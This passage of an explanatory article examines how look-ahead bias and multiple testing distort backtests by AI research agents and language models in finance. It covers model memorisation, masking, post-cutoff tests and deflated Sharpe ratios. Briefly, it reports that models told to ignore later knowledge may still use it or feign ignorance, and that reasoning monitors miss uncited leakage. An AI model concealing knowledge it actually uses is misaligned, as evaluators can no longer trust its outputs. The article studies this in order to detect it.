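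The choice of cut date affects whether the test catches a leak. Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, including news matched by calendar date and the next day's return placed in the prompt. The agents traded only every fifth day, so cuts at fixed points in the period mostly fell on days without a decision. These cuts missed 12 of the 48 leaks, all in the 2026 runs. Cuts on decision days caught all 48 and raised no false alarms.

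The check depends on correct publication times. If the only date on file for Amazon's results is 31 March, the last day of the quarter, the replay treats them as already public and the check passes. It also can't detect survivorship bias, because the list of companies is the same in every replay. A person has to compare a sample of records with the original filings and find out where the list of companies came from.

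Research agents add a newer kind of data leak, because the tools they often use to search documents may learn from earlier queries. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) tested such tools on correctly dated queries and found that retrieval improved when their memory included queries from later dates. In one set-up, ten later queries were enough to improve it. By the same logic, an agent that keeps notes from its work on 2022 and then proposes theories for 2020 has look-ahead even if every document is correctly dated.

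### What language models recall

Point-in-time data control what goes into the prompt, but not what the model learned in training. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured what GPT-4o had learned by asking it for historical figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. The model's training data end in October 2023, so later dates served as a comparison.

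| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Month and year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 90% correct | 21% correct |
| Exact date of those headlines | 47% correct | 8% correct |

Recall was weaker for smaller companies. Over roughly the last ten years before the cutoff, the average error for month-end share prices was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. Other models show similar recall. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on 2,000 market questions about 2022 and early 2023, and reported a score of about 85% on questions about prices.

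Telling a model to ignore later events may not stop it from using what it knows about them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the rest.

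Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether that second result is the obedience it appears to be. A correct forecast of a past event could come from skill or recall, and a wrong one could be a real error or simulated ignorance. They prove that under these conditions the outputs can't reveal what the same model would have forecast without the later text. The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. For example, a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis may label the tone of a 2007 article about housing as negative when a reader at the time would have called it optimistic.

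The proof shows that recall could explain any result, but not how much of a given result it explains. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tried to estimate this for Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023. They gave the model a company's name and a date and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall as the combined probability the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99% with no news in the prompt.

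They then had the model score 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share, and estimated roughly this relation:

next-day return (%) = 0.141 × score + 0.162 × score × recall + other terms

A good headline was associated with an extra return of 0.141% when the model recalled nothing and 0.303%, more than double, when recall was complete. The second coefficient has a t-statistic of 3.64.

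Memory is not the only possible explanation. Models recall the days that journalists wrote about most, and prices tend to move more on those days, so a good headline could be more useful even to a reader with no memory of them. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 2024, after the cutoff, and the effect was no longer significant (t = 1.06). This does little to show which explanation is right, because recall was so close to zero throughout 2024 that it hardly varied. Their simpler test is more convincing, because the model's answers to the question about only a name and a date, with no headline, predicted returns before the cutoff (t = 3.53) but not after it.

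Gao and colleagues also found that the headline scores still predicted returns in 2024, with a t-statistic of 6.47, so the model could extract useful information from news it had never seen. The results of a backtest on earlier years reflect both that ability and the model's recall of those years.

### How memory enters a theory

A research agent usually proposes a formula, which the backtest then runs without consulting the model again. Knowledge of 2020 could still affect a backtest of that year, because the model may have chosen the formula based on training data about 2020.

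Suppose the agent in the running example proposes that companies with subscription income outperform others when people travel less. It gives a plausible reason and a formula, which passes the replay check because every number in it was available on the day. The formula does very well in the design data from 2019 to 2023, which include the pandemic. The idea looks new to the reviewer, but the model was trained on thousands of articles about which shares had risen in 2020 and why.

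The same goes for ideas from research. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) raised the concern that models may behave according to the theories and findings in their training text. Academics mostly publish the patterns that worked, so a model that has read the journals starts its search from patterns already selected for success. If the ledger shows 100 trials, the true count also includes all the tests behind those publications. Human analysts have this problem too. An analyst who tests an idea on data from 2020 also remembers that year, though she has read far less about it than the model has and can be asked where the idea came from.

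Jia's HindsightBench comes closest to a direct test, because its models write hypotheses rather than forecasts. For each monthly snapshot, a model drafted eight trading hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. Jia compared the share of bearish hypotheses in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008 and March 2020, with the share in three calm years. Jia also varied the dating of the snapshots while keeping their data the same. One version removed the date and other clues to it, another restored only the date, and a third used a false date 66 months from the real one, as if figures from September 2014 were labeled March 2020.

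Adding the date made the hypotheses for crisis months significantly more bearish relative to the calm years in all six models from 2026 and four of five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 where Jia could measure the effect. The most telling evidence comes from the false dates, where Claude Haiku 4.5's bearish hypotheses followed the false date rather than the data by a margin of 49.5 percentage points. The model was writing from what it had read about the period.

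This is evidence of knowledge of a period, not necessarily recall of exact returns, and Jia did not test whether the hypotheses would have made money. Recall also doesn't always affect the hypotheses. Llama 3.1 70B could recall market outcomes up to its cutoff, yet the date had no measurable effect on what it proposed. A firm therefore has to test the model it uses. Jia put the cost of a full audit at $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model, which is far less than a firm could lose by trading on a remembered idea.

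### Ninety-one runs under tighter controls

Wang's benchmark measures what language models earn in a test that guards against most of these leaks. Six models traded the 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. After the close of every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and only the news published by then. Its orders were filled at the next open, with trading costs included. It could hold at most ten stocks and could not bet on falling prices. Wang ran each period twice, once with real names and once "blind", with aliases for companies, day numbers for dates and rescaled prices.

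| Blind runs, average return | Training cutoff | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | February 2026 | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
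| Simple trend-following rule | none | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | none | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

All six models beat the index fund in the falling market of 2022 by holding cash, which does not necessarily show skill. In that year's blind runs, they had an average of only 44% of their money in shares. In the 2020 crash, holding cash cost them money. They had 69% in shares at the February peak, 14% at the March bottom and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

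To separate such effects from stock picking, Wang compared each run's daily returns with four known sources of return: the market, company size, growth shares and momentum. In the median run, these accounted for 78% of the result. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. A real edge could easily go undetected in a single run, since its alpha has a standard error of about 7% a year. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

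The individual trades were no better. Wang replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill would average the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents landed at the 54th. They preferred shares with good news, but two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines. Luck also made a large difference, as two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

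Memory had surprisingly little effect in Wang's set-up. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about how individual shares had moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the truth, against 0.25 for periods after its cutoff, but its forecasts were no better with real names than without them. Across 43 pairs of runs, real names raised the return by 1.3 points and beta by 0.21, so the main effect was that the agents held more of the market. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found for headlines and Jia for hypotheses, probably because recall depends on the model and the question. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that memory will have as little effect in a new set-up.

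The comparison with the trend-following rule counts less against the agents than it seems to, at least for 2020, because that rule also gained from a list of companies that went on to do well. The agents were small to mid-sized models with public data and no tools, so stronger ones may do better. They also picked trades directly rather than writing theories for a computer to apply. Wang found them much better at following rules. An instruction to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or bad markets cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and did so in all six comparisons. The results give reason to doubt a language model's own market judgement, but they don't show whether one can propose a good rule.

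### Hiding names and dates

Masking is the easiest remedy, but models can often identify the company anyway. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, numbers and dates from the opening remarks of earnings calls. GPT-4o still named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones. It identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from remarks about production delays and a large order.

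Masking hides a company's identity better in short texts. Given single masked headlines about the largest firms, GPT-4o named the company 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for always guessing the company with the most headlines. A model can also identify a company without knowing its future. Given a month of masked headlines, GPT-4o named the company slightly more often after its training cutoff, when it could not have known what happened next, than before it (29% against 21%, though on only 133 cases).

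Models can also infer dates from context. For GPT-5.4-mini, Jia traced 57% of the total effect to other clues in the prompt and the rest to the date itself. Jia writes that masking "removes the trigger, not the knowledge". *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that divide money among asset classes, found similar evidence. On the paper's measure of utility, gpt-4.1-mini with dates hidden beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 afterwards. Markets differed between the two periods, so this evidence is only suggestive.

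Even where masking works, it removes facts that an investor at the time would have used, so a masked model may do badly because it lacks those facts. A more basic limit for research agents is that hiding the dates does little to stop them from proposing theories they remember. An agent can propose what worked in the past decade without knowing which years the test covers.

Another approach is to have a second model inspect the reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that flags evidence from after the simulated date and makes the first model answer again without it. This catches a model that cites next year's earnings, but not one that uses such knowledge without citing it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that a reasoning record free of future facts does not rule out leakage.

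### Testing after the training cutoff

For an existing model, the cleanest fix is to test it only on events after its training data end, which it can't recall. This works as long as web search is off and the firm knows when the data end. Developers' published cutoffs are only a guide to that date. Jia located the month in which each model's recall of market outcomes faded. For five of the seven models with a published cutoff, that month came three to eight months before the cutoff, and for GPT-5.4-mini it came one month after. Faded recall doesn't rule out some remaining knowledge of later events, so the cautious choice is to start the test period after the later of the two dates.

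Using only data from after the model's training cutoff makes the test short. In the running example, the firm had planned to use 2024 and 2025 as its holdout. If the agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff is January 2026, the model may have read about both years, and sealing the price data does not change that. By early December 2026 the clean period is about ten months long. Even if the theory's true Sharpe ratio is 1.5, its expected t-statistic over ten months is only about 1.4, and a weaker theory would need many years of data. Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose cutoff is a year earlier, would allow almost two years of testing and an expected t-statistic of about 2, so the firm has to choose between a newer model and a longer test.

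Researchers often report a long backtest as the main result and add a few months after the training cutoff as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this check is weak because, with so few observations, a large drop in performance can easily fail to reach significance. Readers may then mistake "no significant difference" for evidence that the backtest is sound. If the later period is long enough to be informative, it should be the main result.

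A large drop in performance after the training cutoff is also hard to interpret. According to Jia, *Profit Mirage* found that the Sharpe ratios of five trading-agent systems fell by 51% to 62%. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) uses the fall in return relative to buying and holding as its main sign of look-ahead. Such drops could mean that the models were recalling past events, but strategies also do worse because markets change or because they were overfitted.

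### Models that stop at a fixed date

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the simulated date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, but still took about 2,000 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor.

Yan and colleagues used the series to measure look-ahead directly. They scored 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024, first with the model from the year before each headline and then with the latest model for all years. A portfolio that followed the scores had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 without look-ahead and 3.65 with it. The part of the latest model's score that the earlier models did not share still predicted returns, by 26.4 basis points for a typical difference in score (t = 10.65). So most of the signal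 was real, but some was hindsight. The portfolio changed every day, so after trading costs an investor would have kept much less than either ratio implies. Larger models memorize more, so the share of hindsight may well be higher in the models that firms use.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger series, with 4 billion parameters. On seven tests of common-sense reasoning, their 2024 model averaged 58.1%, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of the same size. These results are less encouraging than their argument that avoiding look-ahead reduces performance very little. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, Yan and colleagues measured both series at 23% to 24%, no better than guessing.

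Models this weak can judge whether a headline is good news, but they can't do the work of a research agent. They are more useful for checking theories that depend on a language model to score news or earnings calls. The firm can repeat the scoring with these date-limited models and see how much of the profit remains. A small drop is reassuring, but a large one may partly reflect the models' weakness. The check can't be used on a theory that consists only of a formula on prices, because it has no scoring step to repeat.

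Even these models may contain some information about the future. Yan and colleagues used current models to select documents and turn them into training questions. They limited each question to words from the source document plus a list of connecting words, but a model trained on later data could still be more likely to select documents that turned out to matter.

### Logging predictions in advance

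The last remedy is to record predictions before the outcome exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects language models' estimates of economic statistics before the official release. Neither data errors nor model memory can leak an outcome that nobody knows yet, provided the log has a trustworthy timestamp and keeps every prediction. Hashing the rule at registration, as Benhamou and colleagues do, serves this purpose.

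The drawback is that the firm must wait for a record to build up, and it cannot rerun days that have passed. If a theory calls a language model every morning to read the news, replacing that model with a newer one creates a new theory with no record. If the agent has instead written the theory down as a fixed formula, the firm can retire the model that proposed it, and the record that began on the day of registration keeps growing.

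## Correcting results for the number of theories tried

Even with clean data, the best of many worthless theories usually has a good backtest, because luck raises some Sharpe ratios and the search reports the highest. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) compares this to an adviser who writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. A month later, the adviser does the same with only those who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts and don't know that the other 10,230 each received a wrong one.

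A reviewer who sees only the agent's winning theory is in the same position as those ten people. The trial ledger shows how many theories the agent tried, and several methods use that number to correct the result.

### How high luck can reach

For N independent trials without any real edge, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best one is approximately:

expected best = s × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

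Here s is the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios, γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. The function z(p) gives the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so z(0.99) is 2.33.

In the running example, N is 100. Suppose the Sharpe ratios in the ledger have a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck alone would produce a similar spread, because a Sharpe ratio estimated from five years of returns has a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, the bracket comes to 2.53, and the expected best Sharpe ratio is about 1.27. The table shows the same calculation for other values of N.

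| Independent trials | Expected best by luck | Chance that luck alone reaches 1.5 | Deflated Sharpe ratio of a 1.5 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 13% | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 74% | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | nearly 100% | 0.17 |

A single worthless theory would almost never reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, but about one in eight searches through 100 such theories will find at least one that does. The highest Sharpe ratio expected from worthless theories rises slowly with the number tried, from 1.27 for 100 theories to 1.93 for 10,000. A strong enough pattern can therefore stand out even in a very large search.

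According to Bailey and colleagues, even a small search of 45 independent variations on five years of daily data is likely to produce a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 by chance. They also built a tool that tests calendar rules, such as buying on the sixth day of the month, on random prices. Over 400 runs, the winning rules had Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 on the prices used to choose them and on zero on new prices.

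### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this bar into a test. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a theory's true Sharpe ratio exceeds what the best of the recorded trials would reach by luck:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the theory's daily Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the best daily Sharpe ratio expected by luck alone, and T is the number of days. Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how often extreme days occur. For normally distributed returns, skewness is 0 and kurtosis is 3.

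Dividing by √252 converts yearly Sharpe ratios to daily ones, so the theory's 1.5 becomes 0.0945 and the bar of 1.27 becomes 0.0797. The difference times √1,259 is 0.52, and with near-normal returns the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the result is Φ(0.52), or 0.70. If the agent had tested only this theory, the bar would be zero and the result would be above 0.999.

Researchers usually require at least 0.95, which this theory could reach only with a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0. A search through 100 worthless theories would produce a best Sharpe ratio that high only about once in 300 times, rather than the once in 20 that 0.95 suggests. This is because the test subtracts the Sharpe ratio the best theory would be expected to reach by luck, then requires a further margin for error.

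The 0.70 also does not mean that the theory has a 70% chance of being true, because that chance depends on how many of the agent's theories are true to begin with. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this kind of confusion among five common errors.

Assuming near-normal returns matters little in this example. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, which means frequent bad shocks, the result falls only to 0.69. But the formula accounts only for shocks that appear in the data, so a rule that sells insurance against crashes can pass easily if the five years contain no crash. The formula also treats days as independent, although turbulent days tend to cluster. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that allows for this clustering.

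The result is more sensitive to s, which near-copies in the ledger can lower. A firm can use the theoretical value of s instead. In the running example, this changes s from 0.5 to 0.45, which lowers the bar to 1.13 and raises the deflated Sharpe ratio to 0.79. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses the theoretical value because most trials in its ledger recorded measures other than Sharpe ratios. With 545 trials and only 139 test days, its bar was 0.26 a day, or more than 4 a year, and none of its strategies came close to it.

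### When the trials resemble each other

The formula for the expected best assumes independent trials, but research agents spend much of their time revising earlier ideas. Two rules with look-backs of 20 and 21 days hold nearly the same shares, so the second gives luck almost no new chance. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of trials:

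effective number = N² / (sum of all squared correlations between trials)

The sum covers the full correlation table, including each trial's correlation of 1 with itself. For 100 unrelated trials, the sum is 100, so the effective number of trials is 100.

Suppose the agent's 100 trials were five ideas with 20 versions each, and that versions of the same idea have a correlation of 0.9. The sum is then about 1,640 and the effective number of trials is six. With six trials, the bar falls to 0.65 and the deflated Sharpe ratio of the best theory rises from 0.70 to 0.97, so the theory now passes on the same backtest.

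That is too generous, because twenty versions with a correlation of 0.9 still have 20 slightly different chances to do well by luck. The expected best of these 100 trials is about 0.86. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then 0.92, which narrowly fails. Reporting the result for both the raw and the effective count is safer than picking one.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) estimates the effective number from correlations between the settings that the search tried. For a research agent, correlations between daily returns are a better basis, because two formulas that look nothing alike can lead to the same holdings.

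White's Reality Check, a test from 2000, avoids the count. It shifts each trial's returns so that no trial has an edge, builds thousands of artificial histories by resampling blocks of days, and records the best result in each. Every trial uses the same resampled days, which preserves the similarity between near-copies. The reviewer checks how often these best results, which are due to luck alone, match or beat the best real result. The test requires every trial's daily returns from the ledger.

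### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask whether picking the best backtest works better than picking a theory at random. Their method starts from a table with a row for each day and a column for each trial, so 1,260 rows and 100 columns in the running example. It then goes through these steps:

1. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks of about 79 days.
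2. Take eight blocks and find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
3. Rank that trial against the other 99 on the remaining eight blocks.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks out of 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits of the data in which the theory that performs best on one half falls below the median on the other half. If all the theories are worthless and independent, it should be around 50%, because the chosen theory's rank on the other half is random.

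Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of a calendar rule on 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of overfitting was 55%. They then planted a real effect by raising returns in the first five days of each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, and the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. They say it is customary to reject a strategy when this probability is above 5%, a rule that would have rejected the real effect too.

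Weaker effects are harder to detect. In another simulation, one theory had a Sharpe ratio of 1 over the full 1,000 days and the other 99 had a ratio of exactly zero. The estimated probability of overfitting was 70% to 80%, and 40% to 50% with twice as many days. These figures are high partly because the worthless theories were made to average exactly zero, so whatever one gained in one half of the data it had to lose in the other.

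The most awkward limit for a research agent is that, according to Bailey and colleagues, each adaptive search should contribute only its final result to the table. An agent that runs 100 trials to improve one idea would supply a single column, leaving nothing to rank. A firm would have to run many separate searches to use the method as they intended, whereas the deflated Sharpe ratio needs every trial.

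The measure can also mislead in both directions. Padding the table with hopeless theories makes the winner's rank look stable, so the probability is low. If all the theories are about equally good, their ranks shuffle at random and the probability is high, even though any of them would make money. An agent that tries to minimize the measure will overfit to it.

### Higher hurdles and the false discovery rate

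A simpler correction raises the t-statistic that a theory needs. The Bonferroni method divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To limit the chance of even one false winner among 100 theories to 5%, each theory must be significant at the 0.05% level, which requires a t-statistic of about 3.5. The running example's t-statistic of 3.4 falls just short. Holm's version sets the same threshold for the best theory and slightly lower ones for the rest. Both methods work however the trials are correlated, but they are stricter than necessary when many trials are near-copies.

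Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, express the penalty as a "haircut" on the Sharpe ratio. One way to calculate it is to multiply the theory's p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme by luck) by the number of trials, then convert the result back to a Sharpe ratio. In the example, 0.0008 times 100 is 0.08, which corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.75 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.78, a haircut of almost half.

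A firm that trades dozens of theories can tolerate a few false ones as long as most are real. It may therefore prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted theories that are false. The usual procedure is to rank all 100 theories from lowest p-value to highest and give each rank its own limit. To keep the rate at 5%, the limit is 0.05% for the first theory, 0.10% for the second, 0.15% for the third and so on. The firm finds the last theory that meets its limit and accepts it along with every theory ranked above it. The example's winner, at 0.08%, is over its own limit, but if the runner-up has a p-value of 0.09%, both are accepted because the runner-up is within its limit of 0.10%.

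This makes near-copies a problem again, because a lucky theory and its variants can make it easier for one another to pass. The guarantee holds on average over many searches, so it offers little assurance to a firm that runs only one. A stricter version, BHY, holds under any pattern of correlation. For 100 trials, it divides every limit by about 5.2.

All these methods rely on a count of theories, but agents often combine several signals into one. *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) shows that this quickly adds to the bias. Five random signals that each happen to have a t-statistic of 1 have a combined t-statistic of about 2.2, since the profits add up while much of the noise cancels. If a researcher combines the best three of 20 random signals, the result needs a t-statistic of almost 5 to be significant at the 5% level. Roughly, combining the best k of n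 signals creates almost as much bias as picking the single best of n to the power k, so combining the best three of 100 is almost as biased as picking the best of a million.

### Gençay's tests of research agents

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the two main corrections to agents whose system logged every test. The agents built strategies for 453 large US shares from a fixed menu of price and volume features. They used data from 2017 to 2021 to design the strategies, and the test period ran from 2022 to 2025. Another experiment used 39 exchange-traded funds, with design data from 2007 to 2016 and a test period from 2017 to 2025.

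| Strategy | Trials | Sharpe ratio, design data | Sharpe ratio, test period | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Probability of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted oracle | not counted | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Best by gpt-4.1 | 102 | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 1% |
| Best by claude-sonnet-5 | 100 proposed, 80 valid | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 | 51% |
| Five shorter gpt-4.1 runs | 18 each | not reported | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.29 | not reported |
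| Best by gpt-4.1 on 39 funds | 20 | 0.37 | −0.23 | not reported | 80% |

The oracle, which contained the next day's return, passed because its profits were not due to luck. It did even better in the test period because the leak was still there. A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any reviewer suspicious, but a reviewer might mistake a subtler leak that produced a ratio of 2 for skill.

The winner of the main search closely resembles the running example. It traded on reversals, using a measure of recent gains and losses and unusual trading volume. On the design data it beat an equal holding of all the shares, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15. The bar for 102 trials was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was therefore below 0.95. Over the four-year test period the strategy earned 4.7%, while the equal holding earned 40.8%.

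That rejection depended on how Gençay counted trials. The 99 valid proposals used only 22 distinct combinations of features. If Gençay had counted 22 independent trials with the same spread, the bar would have been about 0.93 and the deflated Sharpe ratio about 0.96. The strategy would have passed, and it failed soon afterwards. Proposals with the same features can differ in their settings, so 22 is probably too low, but the example is a good reason to be wary of low effective counts.

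The probability of overfitting was only 1%, so it gave no warning. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank while its own edge disappeared. On the 39 funds, the same measure was 80% before the test period began and correctly predicted a failure. A firm needs both measures, and it also needs to check the absolute return on later data.

The five shorter runs are harder to interpret. All five produced the same family of strategies, which buy when volatility breaks out of its usual range, and each made 26% to 33% in the test period. Gençay rejects them because their deflated Sharpe ratios were low. They also earned less than the equal holding. The agreement between runs adds little evidence, since one model given the same instructions tends to repeat itself, and three of the five strategies were nearly identical.

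Gençay also checked whether any strategy could pass the test, since a test that rejects everything would be useless. A strategy counted as "certified" if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio in the test period excluded zero. Over nine years, two passive benchmarks passed, a fund tracking the S&P 500 with a ratio of 0.85 and an equally weighted portfolio of the 39 funds with 0.71. Trend-following, long one of the best-documented patterns in markets, failed with a ratio of 0.49. A portfolio with random weights had a ratio of 0.55.

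Certification therefore shows that an investment made money, but not that it had alpha. Passing also requires a long record. In the four-year test of the main search, even the S&P 500 fund had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.67, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.3.

Two human theories did no better. A signal that Gençay had specified in advance lost 13% on the 39 funds. Gençay's own trading system for gold gained 34% in the decade used to design it, then lost 13% over nine years in which gold gained 257%. The penalty for multiple trials was almost zero for both, so their failures had other causes.

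The study covers two models, and newer ones may do better. Its list of shares has survivorship bias, which makes active strategies look better than they are, so their failure is more telling. But the agents could use only price and volume features, and the test period in the 39-fund experiment contained a historic rise in shares and gold, which hurts any strategy that moves in and out of the market. The results are good evidence that a strong backtest from 100 trials can mean very little, but much weaker evidence that research agents can't find anything.

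### From 280 signals to a handful

Corrections for the number of trials remove fewer theories when there is more data. In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a language of 66 accounting items and 24 operations, and tested its signals on US shares from 1963 to 2024. The agent worked on eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment. In each of seven rounds, it proposed five signals per pair, with a predicted direction and a reason for each, and saw the results before the next round.

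| Test | Signals that passed |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 280 |
| t-statistic above 1.96 in the predicted direction | 159 |
| Still significant alongside the other signals for the same pair of themes | 38 |
| *Of those 38:* | |
| BHY correction at 5% | 30 |
| Bonferroni correction at 5% | 24 |
| Still significant after 2010 | 16 |
| Adds to the ten most similar published signals (34 testable) | 9 |
| Alpha beyond five standard factors | 8 |
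| Alpha in a rival factor model | 5 |

Correcting for 365 tested signals removed at most 14 of the 38. The 365 seem to include a set generated without the agent. Most of the 38 survived largely because the data cover 61 years. Over that span, even a signal with a modest Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 3.9, just above the Bonferroni hurdle of about 3.8.

Most of the signals that failed did so when Liu and colleagues tested whether they were new. A factor model estimates how much of a signal's return comes from patterns that investors already know, such as the tendency of profitable companies to outperform. Only eight of the 38 signals had a significant alpha in the best-known model. In a separate test against a library of 209 published signals, nine added something beyond the published signals most closely related to them, six of them with a t-statistic above 3. The paper's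 count of about six to nine survivors comes from this second test.

A signal can pass one of these tests and fail the other. One signal multiplies a company's debt level by the growth of its factories and equipment. It had a t-statistic of 4.75 after controlling for similar published signals, the highest in the study, but its alpha had a t-statistic of −0.37. The formula was new, but a fund could have earned the same return from factors it probably already held. Only one signal in the paper, a blend of two ideas about debt and investment, passed nearly every test. Its alpha had t-statistics of 2.3 to 2.6, which would not be significant after correcting for 38 tests.

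The agent seemed to learn as it went, since the share of its proposals that passed the first test rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth. But the proposals were tested on the same data it learned from, so some of the improvement is probably overfitting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that readers sceptical of results without a holdout can treat the survivors as promising candidates.

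### What a strict hurdle costs

Every correction that rejects false theories also rejects some true ones. Suppose agents propose 10,000 theories, of which 500 (5%, as in the earlier example) rest on a real pattern with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

| Data | Required t-statistic | Real theories accepted | Worthless theories accepted | Share of accepted theories that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 94 | 216 | 70% |
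| 5 years | 3 | 15 | 13 | 46% |
| 20 years | 2 | 297 | 216 | 42% |
| 20 years | 3 | 111 | 13 | 10% |

With five years of data, raising the hurdle from 2 to 3 removes almost all the worthless theories, but it also removes 79 of the 94 real ones, and nearly half of the theories that pass are still false. The same hurdle works well with twenty years of data. Requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 after 100 trials is even stricter over five years. A theory with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5, which most funds would welcome, would reach the required measured ratio of 2.0 only about 13% of the time.

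The right hurdle therefore depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, propose setting it by an acceptable ratio of missed to false discoveries. A firm that can trade a doubtful theory with a small sum can use a lower hurdle than one that has to commit a large sum at once. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) makes the related point that a score grading a backtest's robustness matters less than whether the rule for accepting or rejecting theories works and what that rule costs.

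### How many published findings are false

Researchers disagree about how severe the problem is, even for theories studied for decades. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3 and that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. Hou, Xue and Zhang later retested 452 published anomalies under stricter standards. Liu and colleagues report that 65% failed, or 82% after adjusting for multiple tests.

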